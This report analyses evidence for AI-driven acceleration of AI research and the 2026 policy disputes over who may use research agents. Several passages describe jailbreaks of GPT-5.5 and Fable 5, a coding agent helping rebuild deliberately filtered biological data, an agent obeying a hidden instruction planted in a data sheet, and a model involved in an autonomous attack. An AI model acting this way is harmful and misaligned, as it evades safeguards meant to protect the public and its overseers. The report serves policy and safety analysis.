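METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks on their assessment and interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. If the total speed-up were 1.9 times, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

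The choice of models affects the estimate because Anthropic's strongest models are private. Adding the unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks these models rule out an argument one could make from the public models alone, that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate.

The two readings lead to different forecasts. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and have just gained 19. They will gain at least another 19 next year if the pace has changed for good, but only 10 if the extra nine points were a one-time jump. Scores from a few more models should show which reading is right, provided that someone outside the company can see them.

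METR's result is worth taking seriously partly because it surprised people who were well placed to predict it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Mowshowitz says METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one.

### The feedback argument

The case for an intelligence explosion starts from a fixed number of chips. Better software lets those chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. These researchers improve the software further, so the same chips can do even more research. But improvements get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. Progress accelerates if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

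Economists describe the difficulty using *r*, the returns to research effort, defined as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, but the AI workforce has also doubled, so it takes the same time. If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much work, which twice the workforce finishes in 29% less time. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much work and therefore twice as long. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so the loop accelerates only if *r* is above 1.

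That calculation leaves out experiments, which also use computing power. Under Cotra's equal weighting of labour and computing power, doubling the labour without adding chips raises research output by only 41%. The factor then becomes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2), and *r* has to be above 2 for the loop to accelerate. The table shows how long it would take to make software about a thousand times as efficient (ten doublings) if the first doubling takes six months.

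| Returns to research effort (*r*) | If only labour matters | If labour and computing power matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 years | 132 years |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years | 17.5 years |
| 2 | 1.7 years | 5 years |
| 3 | 1.3 years | 3.1 years |

With *r* at 1.2, a shortage of experiments turns an explosion into steady progress that slows over time. The table assumes that agents already do all the research and that nobody buys more chips. But companies are buying chips as fast as they can, so the slow cases underestimate the pace. The fast cases may overestimate it, since nobody knows whether software can become a thousand times more efficient.

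Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about this loop. Erdil would count it as an explosion only if it continued through many tenfold improvements and produced about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give that more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly once agents do all the research.

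### How far labour can replace computing power

Cotra's equal weighting also assumes that extra labour keeps helping forever, although by less and less. That may be too optimistic if every promising idea needs a large training run, or too pessimistic if clever researchers can learn the same thing from small ones.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 1, the value in Cotra's model, labour can always make up for missing chips, but each further missing chip takes more labour to replace. Below 1, a fixed number of chips limits the speed of research, however much labour is added. The next table shows the speed of research when labour increases and the number of chips stays the same, with both inputs equally important at the start.

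| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3 times | 30 times |

Cotra estimates a tenfold speed-up of researchers for Anthropic. At that level the three cases still look fairly similar, and METR's estimate is so uncertain that it provides little basis for distinguishing them. At a hundredfold speed-up, they differ by a factor of 15. A company could therefore double its speed and then stop accelerating with almost no warning. METR has seen no obvious bottleneck so far, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

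The published estimates don't settle either number. In 2024 Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the returns to research effort for several kinds of software. Their estimate was somewhat below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some other kinds, with wide uncertainty. None of these estimates covers research on today's largest models.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), whom Chan and colleagues cite, examined whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. They fitted two models to data from four AI companies and got opposite answers. When they counted all the computing power available for research, labour replaced it easily. When they allowed for the growing size of the largest models, which means a realistic experiment needs more chips every year, the two were complements. More of one was then of little use without more of the other. Which answer applies depends on whether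 results from small experiments carry over to large models, and the companies know much more about that than outsiders do.

Anthropic's code output has increased eightfold. A discussion of the analysis by Kwa considers a case in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half of the time. Even if writing code became instant, researchers could then only double their output, so they would have no use for eight times as much code. The increase therefore suggests that either code can partly replace other work, for example by letting researchers test more ideas, or much of the new code adds little. One commenter's team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones only about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

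### Whether agents can choose what to study

More labour helps little if the agents pursue poor questions. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but points out that agents settled a famous problem about fluids without that ability.

Patel also thinks it matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want concepts, and proving a long list of minor conjectures wouldn't satisfy them. AI companies will take an improvement that nobody understands if it makes models cheaper to train or more capable, so trying thousands of variations and borrowing ideas from neighbouring fields could be very valuable to them.

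Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers published it in 2017, and many of them had already seen that attention, its main component, made training easier to spread across many chips. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If he is right, persistent agents might find the next such design sooner than people would. But tracing the path to a successful idea afterwards is much easier than picking it out from all the ideas that looked as promising in 2015.

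There is some direct evidence that models can rank ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Someone still had to come up with both ideas, but the skill would help a company without enough computing power to test all its ideas waste fewer experiments.

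### Why new data may not settle the matter

The findings of the CSET workshop, published in January 2026, give reasons to doubt that these disagreements will fade as evidence arrives. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off early. They often talked past each other because they had different ideas about how automation proceeds.

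Toner and colleagues describe four ways that automating AI research could play out. In the first, AI does a growing share of the research, the gains compound, and productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. The second starts the same way, but extra research yields too little for the gains to keep compounding, so AI levels off. In the third, the tasks that agents can't do limit overall progress, as in the formula for bottlenecks. In the fourth, people keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and agents can't yet do, so research may go very fast while still depending heavily on people.

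All four begin with AI doing more of the research, so the rapid growth in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads is compatible with each of them. An optimist can say the remaining tasks will follow, and a sceptic can reply that companies automated the easy ones first.

Failures are just as ambiguous. At the time of the workshop, models were still bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a sudden improvement once someone fixed them. One model's performance also can't confirm or refute Narayanan and Kapoor's position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that readers won over by the disappointing GPT-5 may have misunderstood the thesis, which is about how society adopts AI.

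None of this makes the positions unreasonable, since a good theory should survive a few surprises. But a forecaster who can explain every result afterwards hasn't learned anything from it. Participants at the workshop agreed that better data would still be worth having, and Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI research as a ladder:

- software and hardware engineering
- running experiments
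- coming up with ideas
- setting the direction of a whole research programme

In January they knew of several benchmarks for engineering, a few for experiments, and none for the upper two rungs. This gap is a problem because full automation depends on those two rungs, and there may be little data on them until shortly before it happens. They suggest tracking how long agents take to get from one rung to the next.

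Other indicators come from inside companies. Managers who trust agents' judgment will give more computing power to experiments that agents designed. A company that stops hiring junior engineers but still hires senior scientists probably expects to automate engineering first. If researchers keep taking on new kinds of work as agents take over the old kinds, that supports the view that people will remain central. Chan and colleagues would also track how researchers spend their time and how companies divide spending between people and computing power. Companies hold nearly all of this information and publish it when they choose. Measurement is also falling behind the models, as Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their November update.

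### Forecasts that came too late and too early

Forecasters' track records are easier to judge than their theories. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though a reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast progress well.

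Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, also looked high at the time, but models reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that length in April.

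The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Agents solved such a problem less than two years after the survey. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. When progress is exponential, the same amount of improvement that took a model from 2% to 4% may later take it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

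The scoring has limits. Todd made only five formal forecasts on the panel. Three outcomes fell within the stated ranges, and in the other two cases progress was faster than Todd predicted. Some of the other predictions were remarks in an article. Most of the questions concerned benchmarks or revenue, and the misses are not independent, because one burst of progress can make many such forecasts wrong together. Todd also correctly expected that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The record is therefore a good reason to raise forecasts of test scores, but a much weaker reason to expect real-world effects to come sooner.

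Forecasts about work have often come too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that one of five predictions settled by September had come true. The correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site collects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often forecasters in general are right.

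Even benchmark forecasts can be too high. According to Epoch AI, forecasters overestimated 2025 progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems. The best score was 72% when they made their forecasts, and many expected it to approach 90% by the end of the year, partly because companies train specifically for this test. It reached about 80%.

The scenario *AI 2027* lies between these cases. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In July they raised this to about 75%. The scenario had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of its pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or later if growth in computing power slows. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but anyone could check their published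 numbers. Revenue exceeded the scenario's forecast, which gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

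Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20%. Suppose Kokotajlo puts it at 55%. If it happens, Erdil's score is (0.20 − 1)², or 0.64, and Kokotajlo's is (0.55 − 1)², or about 0.20. If it doesn't, Erdil scores 0.04 and Kokotajlo about 0.30.

The forecaster with the better score may still have made the worse forecast. If the true chance was 20%, Kokotajlo had a 20% chance of winning with the worse forecast, and if it was 55%, Erdil had a 45% chance of doing so. Over twenty independent questions of this kind, the chance that the worse forecaster scores better falls to about 3% in the first case and 6% in the second. But the first automated AI researcher will arrive only once, so analysts have to judge forecasters on smaller questions that resolve earlier, and skill at those may not fully carry over.

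The score also can't be calculated for a forecast that doesn't state a probability. Patel's "by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year" is one example, though it does give a rough idea of what Patel thinks.

### Checking a forecast before relying on it

A ministry that receives a forecast such as Patel's can start by examining its wording. It has to turn "as good as the best humans at AI research" into a test that an agent could fail, like the battery company's. Small differences in wording can decide whether a forecast was right. For example, the proof about fluids settles the prize problem only because the official wording permits an outside force. Erdil's forecast has two versions, and "before 2029" ends almost a year earlier than "over the next three years".

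The next thing to check is the source's incentives. Company leaders need investors and staff, which gives them a reason to predict early dates. People who campaign for a slowdown also get more attention if the danger looks close. Sceptics also have reputations and books to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, plan to publish a book in 2027. Anthropic's warning that it was close to its own threshold came in a stock-market filing, where a company has legal reasons to mention every serious risk. These incentives are a reason to look for independent evidence, but not to assume the opposite of the forecast. An analyst who had ignored company leaders since early 2025 would have done worse than one who believed them and added a year to their dates.

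Forecasters often leave out bottlenecks. An analyst can ask what they assume about chips, large experiments, data and human approval, and then change one assumption at a time. The forecast is fairly robust if doubling the price of experiments moves the date by three months. A shift of ten years, which can happen in the feedback model, means the forecast is mainly a guess about experiments. Patel's inference from AI research to every other field also needs its own evidence.

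Finally, the analyst should write down in advance which observations would change the estimate. Useful observations are much more likely under one theory than under its rivals. Suppose the analyst thinks the feedback loop is equally likely to keep accelerating or to stall. If benchmark scores had a 95% chance of rising again next year in the first case and a 90% chance in the second, seeing them rise would increase the probability of acceleration only from 50% to 51%.

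Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index is more useful. It projects that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. If the analyst gives the mid-2027 milestone a 70% chance under acceleration and 30% under a stall, reaching it on time would raise the chance of acceleration to 70%, and missing it would lower that chance to 30%. Erdil's predictions for 2027 include AI that can beat any game on the online shop Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil expects these and still has a median of 2040, so their arrival would be no reason to move that date, but their absence might be.

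The measurement has to be precise enough to show whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic named its threshold in advance, yet people still dispute whether the company has crossed it. An analyst who plans to use Claude's share of the work as a measure should decide now which version of the index counts, who outside Anthropic will check the grades, and what to conclude if the company stops publishing the index.

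## How to decide who may use research agents

A company with a finished model has to decide who may use it, even if forecasters disagree about the next one, and its government may have to decide whether to intervene. The company can release the model to everyone, release it only to users it has checked, give defenders a head start, keep it inside the company, or withhold it altogether. Trusted access means giving a risky capability only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. A staged release starts with a few users and adds more as testing continues.

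### From general release to withholding

General release helps research the most, because a graduate student gets the same agent as a drug company and thousands of outsiders look for its faults. The main drawback for researchers is that safeguards wrongly block some of their requests. But once someone finds a way around the safeguards, it is soon available to every user. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of request. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

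A developer that checks its users can loosen the safeguards for people who need the blocked abilities. Claw Times describes three tiers in OpenAI's cyber programme. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders get more precise safeguards for work such as reviewing code and testing patches, and some defenders of critical infrastructure get GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with authorised break-in tests. Researchers have to complete paperwork and wait, and those without a well-known employer may never pass the checks. The checks fail when someone steals a verified account or a verified user turns out to be dishonest.

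A head start gives trusted users access first and other researchers access later. It is wasted if defenders don't use it, and it can leave out people who need early access. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to American organisations and AISI, and Transformer reports that central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere feared this put them at a disadvantage.

A company that keeps a model internal can still use it for defence, as OpenAI did when it searched Linux for flaws. Outside scientists then get only the results the company chooses to produce and can't test the model themselves. Thieves may still take the weights, and the company's own agents may still cause an accident. Withholding the model even from internal use avoids most of that danger, but then nobody benefits. Withholding it this way makes most sense when the possible harm is irreversible and no defence is ready. It fails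 if another developer releases an equally capable model before anyone has prepared.

### How long defenders need

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a model that was better at helping people find and fix software flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

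Suppose also that an open-weight model with the same ability will appear in six months, a delay within the range AISI has measured. Defenders who have the new model need one month to find the flaws, repair them and install the repairs at a cloud company, four months at a hospital group and 18 at a water utility. The table shows how long attackers would have the ability before each organisation had finished its repairs.

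| Decision | Cloud company | Hospital group | Water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 1 month | 4 months | 18 months |
| Two-month head start, then general release | 0 | 2 months | 16 months |
| Checked users only | 0 | 0 | 12 months |
| Withhold | 1 month | 4 months | 18 months |

Withholding the model delays every organisation's exposure by six months, until a substitute is available, but doesn't shorten it, because defenders don't start work until attackers do. The case for withholding would be stronger if the substitute were years away or if defenders used the six months to prepare in other ways.

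A head start is useful until defenders have had the time they need or a substitute appears, whichever comes first. For the hospital group that is four months, and any further delay would disadvantage other users without making the hospitals safer. The water utility would use all six months and still be exposed for a year, so it needs to disconnect its old equipment whatever the developer decides. If the substitute came after three months instead of six, even the hospital group would be exposed for a month.

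Before setting a date, a developer therefore has to ask defenders how long they need. It also has to check that the list includes the people who repair each organisation's software, since the table applies only if they have access from the start. A hospital doesn't need the model if its software suppliers have it, but it still has to install their patches promptly.

### The American measures of June and July

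The United States tried several of these options within six weeks. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of cyber ability. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. TechTarget notes that an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

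The 30 days come before the partners' head start, so they can use up some of the time defenders need. In the example, an organisation that needed the full six months would finish a month late. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate the search for flaws and decide which patches are most urgent. If the clearinghouse halved the hospital group's four months, a two-month head start would be enough.

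On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took a much blunter approach and applied export controls to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and offered Claude Mythos 5, a version without the same safeguards, only to trusted organisations. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

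A suspected jailbreak prompted the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company found that other public models could do the same, and that defenders used this ability every day. It argued that applying this standard generally, and recalling models over such narrow weaknesses, would halt nearly all new releases.

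The government also had reasons for its order. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Fable's safeguards should have blocked this use, but Amazon reportedly discovered that they didn't. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who learns of a gap in the safeguards may not want to spend three weeks finding out how serious it is before acting. Still, the order took the models away from defenders as well as attackers, and nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. A battery company's best electrochemist could have lost access for not being American, while an American criminal would, on paper, have kept it.

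To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a system to detect and block such jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Such a scale could prevent some of these disputes if the parties agree beforehand which score justifies a recall.

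On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI says it told the government about the partners' participation. The law firm Steptoe describes the partners as about 20 organisations approved by the White House, with no public list and no way to apply. OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and should not become the long-term default. In a memo quoted by Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Sam Altman told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

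### Whether this amounts to licensing

The June order expressly rules out using its framework section to create a mandatory licence, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner makes the case more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the model can be released to the public. No single step creates a licence, but a developer that saw Anthropic lose its newest models overnight has good reason to treat a request as an order.

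Critics with different politics reached the same conclusion. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto involuntary approval system, and Fortune describes rules that officials were apparently improvising. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without statutory authority. Export controls let the government block a model without a permit system, though whether using a model on Anthropic's computers counts as exporting it is a separate legal question.

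"Licensing" is a fair description of what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The system since then is harder to judge because the administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework. Conner lists basic questions that outsiders can't answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

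Much of this dispute is about procedure rather than whether governments should ever block a model. Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block models under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Conner accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lead model evaluation instead of intelligence agencies. A civilian evaluator could publish more of its reasoning, but would still need the agencies' knowledge of real attacks.

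### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A defence ministry would pass almost any identity check, so a developer that objects to some military uses has to forbid them in its terms. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, Anthropic refused early in 2026 to let the American military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

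The argument for Anthropic's limits is that a developer knows how its models fail and shouldn't sell them for work where a failure could kill the wrong person. With surveillance, the worry is that agents could let a government watch many citizens with a small staff, when it used to need many analysts, some of whom might have objected. A company is also normally free to decide what it sells.

The argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected leaders, courts and military law should decide how armed forces fight, because voters can't remove a software company's managers. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work in an emergency, and a supplier that can interpret its own terms might forbid a use in the middle of an operation. On this view, the Pentagon had good reason to choose another supplier, but that doesn't by itself justify keeping contractors from using Claude.

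The government's conduct weakened the claim that the company was a risk. Transformer reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview despite the designation. In April, federal appeals judges declined to suspend the designation temporarily but kept the case to decide it on the merits. Some observers suspected that the June export order was part of the same dispute. Steptoe quotes Dean Ball, who had served in the Trump administration, as saying it was unclear whether the motive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme caution about national security.

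Neither of Anthropic's limits would stop most military research. An agent that improves a drone's battery is not an autonomous weapon, even if the drone later becomes one. Terms that covered research would have to name forbidden projects, and a company would struggle to check for such projects on a classified network.

### Why refusals don't secure an agent

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which works best when the harm is visible in the request, as it often is in a chat question. But an agent receives a goal and then carries out hundreds of steps, most of which look the same in a harmful project as in a harmless one. In the experiment by Righetti and colleagues, a coding agent helped restore knowledge that developers had filtered out of a biological model. Earlier researchers had deliberately withheld their dataset, but the agent treated its absence as an ordinary missing-data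 problem and asked whether to contact them or rebuild the data from public sources.

An agent also reads material that its user didn't write. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* cites national-security guidance against mixing instructions, data and tool descriptions in one place. If the battery agent downloads a data sheet with a hidden instruction to send test results elsewhere, it may obey. Refusing harmful requests wouldn't prevent this, because the user hasn't made one.

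The resulting damage depends on the agent's permissions. Many agents use broad credentials that stay valid for a long time. The same roadmap recommends signed permissions that expire after one action. The battery agent could then receive permission to buy one named solvent for up to $200, instead of the password to the purchasing account. The roadmap also recommends matching an agent's freedom to the cost, risk and reversibility of each action, and extending that freedom only as evidence of reliability builds up.

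Identity checks help developers take account of who is asking, which the request alone may not reveal. Logs help investigators connect steps that look innocent on their own. OpenAI can pause GPT-5.6 while a larger model reviews a suspicious conversation, and can then examine other conversations on the same account. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. Developers of research agents still need to improve their record-keeping, since most of the systems Ding and colleagues examined came without the records needed to reproduce a run.

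Suppliers can stop a project even if software safeguards have failed. Cloud laboratories let someone design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots run it in another. The roadmap describes proposals for these laboratories to check their customers and form a security consortium like the one for companies that make DNA.

Suppose an agent's refusals miss 20% of attempts at misuse, the developer's identity checks miss 30% and a supplier's screening misses 10%. If the failures are independent, only 0.6% of attempts get past all three. But someone with a stolen account at a respected laboratory might pass both the identity checks and the supplier's screening. Only the refusals could then stop them, and 20% of such attempts would get through.

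### Risks for the organisation that uses an agent

An organisation that passes every check still faces risks from using a research agent. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the GPT-5.6 models became available for American government work weeks after one of the company's advanced models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. OpenAI also paused some model training in 2026 while it dealt with safety problems. Customers can't assume that the developer has found every fault, so they should be able to cut off an agent's access to their systems immediately.

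Customers can also lose access to the agent without warning. Anthropic's users could not use Fable 5 for almost three weeks, although the company's older models still worked. A laboratory that depends on one model needs a tested alternative, and staff who can continue an experiment without either model.

Silent changes are harder to deal with. According to aicentral, some Fable 5 users at first got weaker answers without being told that the full model had been withheld. Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to notify users whenever the older Opus 4.8 handled a request. If the battery company's agent had analysed half of its cells with one model and half with the other, a difference between the two groups might have come from the change of model. The company should record which model did each analysis. Before uploading unpublished results, it should also ask what data the developer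 keeps.

### Who holds the power to decide

Trusted access gives whoever keeps the list a lot of power. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuses the other. It could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president had invested go ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened, but a secret process would make such abuses hard to detect.

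Leaving the decision to companies has the same weakness. Transformer says that a developer which judges its own safeguards is "grading its own homework". Altman has suggested that fear is effective marketing for a company that wants to keep control of AI, though he runs a competitor of the company in question. An independent evaluator, published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce both dangers. A government can't make a classified test fully public, because an attacker could learn from it, but it could still publish who decides, how long they may take and how many applications they reject.

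RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that decisions about who may use these models are increasingly made without open political debate. Restricting access also harms science, because other laboratories can't repeat an experiment if they aren't allowed to use the agent that did it. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* favours open-weight models for some research partly for this reason, and partly so that a country's laboratories don't depend on a single company.

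Open-weight models also limit what any access rule can achieve. Checking who may use a closed model may have little effect once people can download an equally capable substitute. DeepSeek described its open-weight V4 model, released in April, as three to six months behind the leaders. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so controls have to work at other points.

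American law restricts the options further. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) would include free-speech protections in any licensing system either way. A lawful American rule still wouldn't bind a laboratory in China.

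Testing before publication would at least show developers what they are about to make permanently available. More than 100 researchers have endorsed safety tests for biological models, but Righetti and colleagues cite a finding that developers ran them for fewer than 2.5% of releases.

### Checking limits on military research

Two states that agreed to limit AI-assisted weapons research would need a way to check each other's compliance. One possibility is hardware attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in key to sign a record of the program it has run. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* proposes this so that one institution can rely on another's computing without controlling it. In principle, inspectors could also use it to confirm that a declared data centre had run only approved models, without seeing the results.

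A signed record can show which model was used but not necessarily for what purpose, so inspectors would still have to read the agent's instructions, including the secrets in them. They would also need to know about every relevant computer.

Inspectors who track chips may be unable to detect research that needs little computing power. OpenAI's agents averaged roughly 410,000 tokens a second while they worked on the fluid equations. If one chip can produce 1,000 tokens a second, about 410 chips could match that rate. In a country with a million chips, inspectors who accounted for 99.9% of them would still miss 1,000, enough to run two such projects at once.

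States could more easily limit what comes after the research, such as missile tests or the number of interceptors. Codebreaking produces nothing similar that they could count. Each government would have to rely on spies, leaks and the other's assurances, and would have a strong reason to keep its own research agents working in case the other government had too.
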